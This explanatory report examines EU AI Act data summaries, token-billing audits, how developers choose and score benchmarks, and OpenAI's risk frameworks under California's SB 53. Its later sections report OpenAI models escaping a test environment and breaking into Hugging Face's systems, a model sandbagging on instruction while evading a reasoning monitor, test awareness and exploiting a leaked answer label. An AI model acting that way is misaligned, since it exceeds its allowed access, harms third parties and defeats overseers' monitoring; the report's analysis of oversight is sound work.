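In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues found only five documents to grade, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The best was for Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, and the worst was for Microsoft's Phi-4. The researchers were not sure Microsoft meant the Phi-4 document as a summary under the act. Where the template has a question about public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

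On 7 August, days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, the AI Accountability Lab published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), which covered 38 of the 39 summaries the lab had found. The typical grade was C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. According to the lab, no provider had named the websites it crawled. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which edition, so nobody could look up which pages went into their models. The lab found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one.

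The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission had contacted developers that had not published the form or had not answered informal questions. Fines for breaking the summary rule can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

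### Which models count as separate

The number of missing summaries depends on what counts as a model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6 Preview System Card* describes GPT-5.6 as a family of three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, which costs less; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI published a summary for Luna. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) grades that summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. The lab found no summary for Sol or Terra and still listed both as missing in December.

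The AI Accountability Lab acknowledges that it may be wrong about Sol. If OpenAI built Sol from Luna, OpenAI might not owe a separate summary for Sol unless the two differed enough to be effectively separate models. The lab still plans to treat such cases as separate because it considers both models advanced enough to pose systemic risk.

The Commission's notice settles more of this than the lab suggests. One summary may cover several models if its contents would be identical for each, but it must specify every model. If a provider trains several models from one already on the market, using different additional data for each, each new model's summary can cover only that additional data and link to the original model's summary. In either case, a reader should be able to find a document that names Sol.

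The gap affects later models too. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 among the models that generated training data for GPT-6 Astra, but doesn't say which of the three it used. It also applies its account of Astra's data to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", although it cannot yet know what data those releases will use. The Commission expects an update every six months if a provider trains a model on new data that changes the summary, and sooner if the change is material.

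Developers group their models differently. Google has published one document for a whole family, while Anthropic and Mistral publish separate ones for models in the same family. The lab says these separate documents often reveal important differences. Grouping can also affect deadlines, because models that were already on the market get two extra years. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that providers might present new models as updates of old ones to get the later date, but it did not accuse any company of doing so.

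### Why customers cannot check a token bill

*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* lists prices of $30 per million output tokens for Sol and $6 for Luna. Providers usually hide the reasoning that such models write before answering, partly to keep competitors from training their own models on it, but still charge for it. OpenAI and Google disclose this in their documentation, which *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes. The hidden text can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible text, according to *Token Budgets* (2026).

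If Sol writes 10,000 hidden tokens and then a 500-token answer, the output costs 31.5 cents, of which 30 cents is for text the customer never sees. The provider reports the number of hidden tokens, but the customer can't count them to check. If the provider reported 11,000, the customer would pay three cents more for the same answer.

Visible text is easier to check, but a tokenizer's vocabulary usually allows several ways of splitting the same word. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens, *Dam* and *ascus*. A dishonest provider could report four, *Da*, *ma*, *s* and *cus*, and charge twice as much. It could also attract customers by advertising a price per token 20% below a competitor's, then report 25% more tokens and collect the same amount for each answer.

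A provider that had to publish the probability of each token would find it harder to report a longer split than the model produced, since a customer could see that the model was very unlikely to split the word that way. Many services let a model choose only among the likeliest next tokens, those whose probabilities add up to some share *p*. If a reported split includes any other token, the model could not have produced it, and the customer has grounds to complain. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest split that would pass this test is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

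But a dishonest provider can overcharge without finding the longest split. The researchers wrote a simple program that breaks up some of the longer tokens, checks once whether the result is plausible, and reports the true split if it is not. They tested it on answers to 600 prompts from a public chatbot site, using open models from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families. For one small Llama model, the program could add up to 11.2% to the bill when *p* was 0.99, 1.8% when it was 0.95 and 0.28% when it was 0.90. The extra revenue could exceed the cost of running the check.

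These figures come from a setting, suited to creative writing, that makes the model's choice of words unusually random. The program worked only in such settings, so 11.2% is not an estimate of what customers lose in practice. But a provider that keeps its probabilities secret doesn't need the program and could split tokens however it liked.

The best reason to doubt that overcharging is common is that it would breach a provider's own terms and could ruin its reputation. Artola Velasco and colleagues reply that carmakers falsified emissions data despite the same risks, and that many small providers have less reputation to lose. Their reply is about incentives, and their study does not show that any provider has misreported its tokens.

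### Auditing hidden tokens

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for an outside auditor to check the count of hidden reasoning tokens without reading the reasoning. The provider divides the hidden text into blocks and uses a program the auditor has chosen to compute a fingerprint for each token. The fingerprint is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the token and of its block. The provider then turns each fingerprint into a short code and repeatedly combines the codes in pairs until one remains, which it gives to the auditor. Changing any fingerprint afterwards would change this final code.

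A customer who doubts a bill picks some tokens at random. The provider hands over those tokens' fingerprints and the codes needed to recompute the final code, and the auditor checks that the result matches the original. This catches a provider that invents a total, but a provider could also pad the reasoning with junk before computing the codes. A small neural network therefore scores whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer.

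CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts in tests with reasoning from the DeepSeek-R1 model. When the provider had forged only 10% of the tokens, CoIn detected 40.1%, so modest padding would usually go undetected. CoIn also needs the provider's cooperation, since the provider computes the fingerprints. *Token Inflation* (2026) shows that audits like this can fail when the provider controls the evidence, so an auditor needs some evidence from another source.

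An auditor with access to the model can better detect misreported splits. The method in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates how many tokens the model would normally use for a piece of text and compares that estimate with the count the provider reports. It detects a dishonest provider after about 70 queries and rarely flags an honest one.

The closest thing to field evidence is *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026), which covers providers that make a model produce more text than the customer needs. Its test assumes that if a service already pads its answers, a further push toward longer answers has less effect. Seven of 15 commercial services behaved in a way consistent with padding. But a developer might simply have trained its model to write at length, and a test based only on the answers can't establish intent. Even if a service does pad its answers,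 its token count may be accurate, because the model did produce the extra text. None of these studies documents a provider deliberately charging for tokens that its model did not produce.

### Other units and signed records

Regulators have so far put little weight on tokens. The legal thresholds for advanced models are in FLOP, and the Commission's notice attaches no further duty to any of the three ranges in its template. The AI Act is mainly about safety and fundamental rights, as Artola Velasco and colleagues point out, and does not deal with the accuracy of bills. The choice of unit would matter much more under a levy on tokens, because a company that moved from three characters per token to four would pay a quarter less for handling the same text.

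Characters and bytes, the units computers use to store text, have fixed definitions that no developer controls. Under UTF-8, the usual standard, a plain Latin letter takes one byte and a Cyrillic letter takes two. The Russian sentence below is a translation of the English one.

| Sentence | Characters | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| What is the oldest city in the world? | 37 | 37 |
| Какой самый старый город в мире? | 32 | 58 |

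The Russian sentence is 14% shorter in characters and 57% longer in bytes, so neither unit is neutral between languages. But anyone with the text can repeat either count and get the same answer, which makes both better than tokens for comparing datasets. Switching to either unit in the EU template would achieve little unless the Commission also narrowed the ranges.

Artola Velasco and colleagues favour billing per character. They assume that an answer's price is the sum of its tokens' prices. For the provider to gain nothing by reporting a different split, "Damascus" must cost the same whether it is reported as two tokens, four tokens or eight single letters. Each token must therefore cost as much as its letters do separately, and if all characters have the same price, the only possible price is a flat rate per character. A provider could set that rate by multiplying its price per token by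 its average number of tokens per character. At $30 per million tokens and an average of 0.25 tokens per character, the rate would be $7.50 per million characters.

The provider's costs would still depend on tokens, so its profit would vary from one answer to the next. In their test with the small Llama model, a provider that had earned a 20% margin on every answer would still make a profit on 92.4% of them. The losses tended to fall on answers with few characters per token, such as answers to non-English prompts. This would give the provider a reason to build a better tokenizer for those languages, though it might charge more for them instead. A price per character also doesn't stop a provider from making its answers longer, and a customer can't count hidden characters any more than hidden tokens.

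Publishing the tokenizer would let customers recount the tokens in visible text. Their count could differ from the billed count without any fraud, because models sometimes split text into tokens in unusual ways. A matching count would also prove little if the provider used a different tokenizer from the one it published.

Signed usage records address a different problem. Many customers now buy through intermediaries, whose software may make many calls to several models for a single task. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bill can then count one genuine receipt twice or charge a call to the wrong task. In the paper's system, TokenProv, the provider signs a receipt for each call, and separately submitted records link the call to what the customer authorised, so the customer can reconcile the bill. In tests with five models, this added only 54 to 66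 milliseconds of processing per request. A signature proves who issued a count and that nobody has altered it since, but a provider can still sign an inflated count.

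## Benchmark scores chosen and run by developers

A benchmark score has no correct value, unlike the number of tokens in an answer, which has one regardless of what the provider bills. The same model can score 63% or 90% on the same questions, depending on how the tester marks the answers, and the tester is often the company that built the model.

### Where test scores enter the law

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) uses training compute and technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks", to judge whether a model has "high-impact capabilities". When the Commission considers adding a model below the compute threshold to the strictest class, it must weigh the criteria in *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* (2024), which include the model's number of parameters, the size of its dataset and its benchmark results.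 According to the act's preamble (*Recital 111*, European Commission), benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and systemic risk.

The EU's research centre has published a proposal, in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, to combine scores from a varied set of existing benchmarks into one measure of capability. It would use a statistical method that identifies the main ways in which models' scores differ. A company would find it harder to distort such a measure through any single test. But if developers supplied the scores, any errors in them would carry over into the measure.

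Test results also appear in companies' own reports. Providers that sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, send the AI Office a report on each model before its release. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they must also leave a safety margin in case their tests understate what the model can do. Test results can also appear in the risk summaries that California's SB 53 requires in transparency reports. Neither the code nor SB 53 sets a pass mark.

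### The choices behind one score

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is unusually detailed and shows how many decisions a score depends on.

| Choice | What OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Which test | Retired two cybersecurity tests that had become too easy to tell strong models apart |
| Which version of the model | Ran some tests on a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse dangerous requests |
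| How much elicitation | Gave the model web access, up to 64 helper agents and more than a day to break into a browser |
| How many attempts | Reported results for one attempt and for the best of four on a test of analysing compiled software |
| How to score refusals | Counted them as correct answers in some tests of biological knowledge |
| Which results to publish | Put the higher score in the table when two versions took the same biology test |

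Developers can run and score a benchmark in several defensible ways, and each choice can change the score a great deal. Suppose a model solves a kind of task on 30% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. With one attempt per task, it scores 30%. If the tester gives credit when at least one of four attempts succeeds, the score is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%. If all four have to succeed, the score is 0.3^4, or 0.8%. A regulator worried about hackers should ask for the 76%, since a hacker who fails can try again, while a hospital deciding whether to rely on the model needs the 0.8%, because it needs the model to succeed every time.

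### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. A model that is *d* points ahead of another should win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their matchups, or about 64% for a 100-point lead.

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised that an "experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick, had scored 1,417 on LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the announcement. The score put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. But people who downloaded Maverick got a different version, without the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had pleased voters. LMArena then published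 more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised entries and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. However, Meta had not mentioned that the free version was a different model from the one tested. When LMArena tested the free version, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o. Meta had reported the original score accurately, but for a model that it had fitted to the measure and that the public couldn't download.

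Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) described how companies prepared for the site. The researchers analysed 2 million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Companies can test unreleased models on the site under invented names. To trace these models, the researchers collected about 5,800 comparisons from January to March 2025 and recorded the models' answers about their identity. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 on the main site, and academic labs had none. LMArena publishes scores only for publicly available models, so a company could test many variants and let the public see only one result.

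Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and say they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models less often than competitors' models.

### The best of 27

The regressional form of Goodhart's law, in which picking the top score also picks up luck, is easy to quantify here. An Arena score comes from a limited number of votes, and the usual size of the luck in it is the standard error. If a company tests *N* equally good variants, and luck follows a bell curve, the highest score will on average exceed the true one by *e*(*N*) standard errors, where

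*e*(*N*) = ∫ *x* · *N* · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)^(*N*−1) d*x*.

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at *x*, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of *x*. For 27 variants, *e* is almost exactly 2.

If each model meets opponents of similar strength, the standard error is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, which gives 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

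| Variants tested | Average excess, in standard errors | In points, at 1,000 votes each | In points, at 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues checked the effect by entering the same Cohere model twice. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is only noise. That is correct, but a company that can withhold scores can choose the one that came out higher by chance.

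The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. LMArena's own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table. Singh and colleagues' simulation suggests much larger gains, though their paper gives about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena's *Feedback on Figure 7* points out that the simulation draws scores from a bell curve, and that the researchers' choice of width determines the result. LMArena has the better case on how much luck alone contributes. It also notes that new votes dilute the error. If a company picks a variant based on 3,000 votes and the public then casts 3,000 more, the excess falls by half.

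A company's variants can differ in quality. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, probably in part because one was better at pleasing voters. LMArena considers helping companies find their best model part of a benchmark's job. That is reasonable if readers of the score want to know what voters prefer. But voters' preference for long, cheerful answers had little to do with the Llama 4 model that most people would use, and it would be even less useful to a regulator assessing danger.

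Meta could have gained an advantage by picking the highest scorer of its 27 variants, but nobody outside the company knows how they scored or whether Meta used the scores to choose among them. The customised entry, however, is a documented case of fitting a model to a measure.

Testing more variants also gives a company more of the site's prompts to train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the site's data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that the gain may not carry over to human voters, because a model judges the answers on ArenaHard.

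Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score and to cap private variants at, for example, three at a time. LMArena planned a milder change, under which a company that had tested more than 10 variants in parallel would have its score marked "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in. If companies had to disclose the number of variants and votes, a regulator could make its own correction for luck.

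### OpenAI retires its own coding benchmark

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified as a safety measure. It was part of the company's risk framework, which treated a model's ability to complete software tasks on its own as a key component of one risk level, according to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). The benchmark has 500 problems from public Python projects. For each problem, the model sees a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, and writes a fix. It gets credit if the fix passes a set of tests that it can't see. Developers soon began reporting their scores whenever they launched a model.

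In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular name for a function, and so rejected working fixes.
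- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for.
- The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

The audit covered only problems that a strong model found hard, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the audit still found faults in 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. A model that repaired everything correctly but could not guess the hidden requirements might therefore score only about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

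The other fault pushed scores up. The benchmark's problems come from public websites, which developers use for training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over as many as 15 turns. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI thought almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it used knowledge of a later version of the software to guess what the hidden tests required. OpenAI presents no evidence that any company deliberately trained on the answers, and a developer that collects public code could easily train on them by accident.

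Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI's own scores, on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, use only 484 of the problems, and Epoch AI substantially changed its testing software in February 2026. Two accurate "SWE-bench Verified" scores for the same model can therefore come from different sets of problems and different testing software.

OpenAI designed this benchmark, used it to judge its own models, decided when it was no longer useful, and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI published enough examples for others to check its reasons.

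### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that measures how often a model gets easy things right, whereas most benchmarks reward solving something hard. They tested 18 models on 544 prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions.

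The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers gave credit only for consistent success across repeated tries and all the versions in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%. Some drop is inevitable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

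A developer could truthfully advertise either figure, and the choice matters more for weaker models than for the best ones. The researchers chose starting prompts on which at least one of five earlier models had made a mistake, so the failure rates do not apply to easy questions in general. Google holds back about 80% of the prompts, so outsiders can't repeat the whole test. There is no sign that Google designed the test to favour its own models. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that a competitor's model came first.

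### Counting a refusal as a success

A model may refuse to answer a question about dangerous biology that it is able to answer correctly, so marking refusals as wrong can understate the model's ability. When OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could help a novice create a known biological threat, it reported scores with refusals marked as wrong and with refusals marked as right. It compared both with a threshold based on experts' results.

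| Test | Threshold | Refusals marked wrong | Refusals marked right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The marking rule changed the outcome only for hands-on knowledge. That test has 60 questions, so the scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, uses a third rule, which leaves out the questions a model refuses. Under that rule, Astra would score 38 out of 44, or 86%, also above the threshold. OpenAI concluded from three results above the threshold that it should treat Astra as having "High" biological capability, which brings extra safeguards.

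OpenAI's rule leans towards caution, because refusals can make it overstate what a model knows but not understate it. A model that refused every question would score 100%, so training a model to refuse more can raise its score. OpenAI believes this explains most of the large jumps in Astra's scores. For its tests of more advanced biological work, it reported results from a helpful-only version, which deals with the problem more directly because there are few refusals to interpret.

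Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, calls the scoring of refusals a judgement about whether it is worse to overestimate a danger or miss it. OpenAI disclosed its rule, but its system card does not identify the rule as a value judgement, and the EU's code does not require it to. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where such judgements arise, and that companies explain what they decided at each. This would not force companies to use the cautious rule, but officials could see which ones did not.

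### When a high score sells, and when it brings duties

A high coding score attracts customers, so a developer has reason to give the model good tools, allow several attempts and publish the best variant's result. A high score for helping to make weapons can lead to safeguards, restricted access and a later release, so the developer benefits from putting less effort into that test. Customers should distrust advertised scores that rely on many attempts and generous marking, but both are good practice when testing for dangerous capabilities.

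Developers can use cybersecurity scores both to advertise a model and to assess its risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch announcement advertises a 100% score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. In the system card, OpenAI cites the same ability as a reason for placing Astra in its highest category of cyber risk. The test gives full marks for a flaw if any of five allowed attempts takes complete control, which suits both purposes.

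The system card also warns that the score may be artificially high, because the flaws are historical and may have been in Astra's training data. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and exploited that instead. An overstated score does little harm in a danger assessment, where it leads to unnecessary caution, but it misleads buyers when used in an advertisement. OpenAI built a second version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor.

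Other factors also influence companies. OpenAI's treatment of refusals made Astra look more dangerous, and a developer that understates a risk could face legal penalties or a disaster involving its own product. Still, a regulator has more reason to doubt a low score on a danger test than a high one. It could compare the effort behind a low score with the effort the company makes to impress customers.

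### Tests that bring out too little

The EU's code addresses weak effort by calling for "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods" in Appendix 3.2, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The effort must match what people trying to misuse the model could manage and how its customers are likely to use it. Possible steps include more computing time, better tools and further training. The institute compared this requirement with what eight companies had reported about their tests. Such a comparison can show which methods a company mentions, but it is poor evidence of how hard the company tried.

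OpenAI's browser test shows how much a time limit can affect the result. Astra needed 29 hours to find and exploit unknown flaws in a browser, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release, which had more protections. A test that stopped after 24 hours would have recorded a failure. OpenAI therefore describes its results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Customers can also buy more computing than the tests used. OpenAI sells a Pro setting of GPT-5.5 that runs more computation in parallel. According to the model's system card, as quoted by the blog 4o4-ai, OpenAI tests the Pro setting separately only "in certain cases", where the extra computing could materially affect the risks or safeguards. OpenAI decides which cases those are. OpenAI's models have broken out of a test environment, so testing at full strength is risky and calls for better containment.

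A model may also perform differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI found that Astra sometimes reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, and lists this awareness as a limit on its findings about the model's behaviour. Tests can also contain accidental clues. In one biology test, OpenAI didn't tell the model how many of five candidate proteins were right, but some earlier versions of Astra worked it out from a label in the testing software containing "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test.

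OpenAI tested whether it would notice a model holding back by telling Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of them for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it underperforms without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch such behaviour reliably, which makes a low score from Astra weaker evidence of safety than the same score from Sol.

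## Risk tiers that companies write for themselves: OpenAI's two frameworks

A test score matters to a regulator only if a rule attaches a consequence to it, and under California's SB 53 the developer writes most of that rule. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, the law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. But each large developer decides how many risk tiers to have, what puts a model in each one, and which safeguards follow.

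The developer must then follow its framework, but it can change the framework as long as it publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, describes the duty as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

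This arrangement gives a company's lawyers a reason to promise little, because a developer that breaks a commitment to a specific safeguard at a specific level can face a penalty of up to $1 million. A violation is much harder to prove if the developer committed only to "appropriate" safeguards.

### One company, two frameworks

OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023, before any law required such a policy, and released a second version in 2025. In May 2026, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it presents as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework that the EU's Code of Practice requires of it.

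| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in view | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Risk categories | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
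| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3, but none for manipulation |
| What triggers a level | A written description of what the model can do | The same, often in the same words |
| Safeguards at each level | High: a list for each category. Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified stronger safeguards | None tied to a tier |

The difference in the first row is one reason OpenAI needed a second document. An attack that killed 200 people would be a catastrophe under SB 53 but would fall below the level of harm the Preparedness Framework covers. The newer framework mentions only deaths, while SB 53 also counts serious injuries, though OpenAI says elsewhere in the framework that it covers catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them.

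The categories differ for a similar reason. In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. The EU's code requires developers to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, so OpenAI covers the subject again in its newer framework. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release deals with it better than testing beforehand.

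OpenAI's newer framework keeps the Preparedness Framework's descriptions of the most dangerous abilities but omits what OpenAI must do when a model reaches them. Its Tier 3 for cyber offence repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word. Under the Preparedness Framework, if a model reaches Critical in any category, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Under the newer framework, OpenAI promises measures suited to the model's abilities and undertakes not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds the levels OpenAI itself decides are acceptable.

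OpenAI therefore promises to halt in the document it treats as its own policy, but makes no equivalent promise in the one it wrote for the law. Breaking the promise could still have legal consequences, because SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But a prosecutor would have to show that OpenAI had misled people, which is harder than showing that it had departed from its legal framework.

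Under both frameworks, test results inform decisions but do not determine them. For each automated test, OpenAI sets a score that suggests a model may have reached a given level. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence and makes a "holistic judgment". OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group, although the board of directors can reverse the decision. OpenAI also chooses what to measure and how to measure it, and runs most of the tests.

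### February 2026: "in conjunction with"

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026, was the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework requires protections against "misalignment" for large-scale internal use of models at that level. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and might deceive its developers or sabotage their work. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by not putting these protections in place. The Frontier Governance Framework did not exist yet, so the watchdog treated the Preparedness Framework as the one OpenAI had to follow.

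OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In its view, the framework required these protections only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human direction. It acknowledged to Nolan that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. According to indirect tests and the judgement of OpenAI's own experts, GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this autonomy, though OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure it.

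The framework sets out each level in a table, with a column for the risk and another for the safeguards. The words "in conjunction with" are in the risk column, where OpenAI explains that a model with both abilities could get around the company's controls. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment without mentioning autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review from when the framework came out, had interpreted it the same way as the Midas Project, noting that cybersecurity was the only category to trigger these protections. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

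Other parts of the framework partly support OpenAI's reading. Staff are supposed to choose safeguards by working out how a harm could happen, and an appendix lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one way to show that a misaligned model could not cause it. But a company using that appendix must still meet the requirement by providing evidence about autonomy. OpenAI's evidence was indirect, and the Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

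The Midas Project probably had the better reading. OpenAI's reading was defensible, but the company published it along with the model whose release depended on it, so nobody outside the company could object before the release. The state's attorney general, who enforces the act, would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### July 2026: "of all severity levels"

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean…* that several safety experts thought the models had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had promised to halt development of models that reached that level.

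A model can meet the Critical definition in two ways:

- It can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them, "of all severity levels", in many well-defended critical systems, with no human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack, from start to finish, on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

Johnston thought a plain reading covered the hack, since the models had worked alone over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. He conceded that the phrase "of all severity levels" might require a model to demonstrate the most serious kind of attack, such as one that takes control of the kernel, the core of an operating system.

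That doubt affects only the first route, because the second does not mention severity. Any dispute over the second would be about whether the models' strategy was new and whether Hugging Face was a hardened target, and the framework defines neither term. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, another advocacy group, said that if the hack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked.

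OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the definition. It called the incident unprecedented and promised to publish a technical report after a review. Two weeks later, OpenAI mentioned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed Sol as High rather than Critical, but it did not name the stronger model.

Johnston also revived the February argument, saying that a model that had operated by itself for days plainly had long-range autonomy, so even on OpenAI's reading it needed the protections against misalignment. OpenAI later partly answered this in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which explained that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every test in which a model used tools. In September the company added that, judging by later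 tests, the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the hack. That implies OpenAI had protections that would have worked but was not using them where the models were running.

### What happened when Astra reached Critical

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and earlier posts, the company was testing another model, GPT-6 Astra, while the Hugging Face review continued. Astra had played no part in the hack.

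| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
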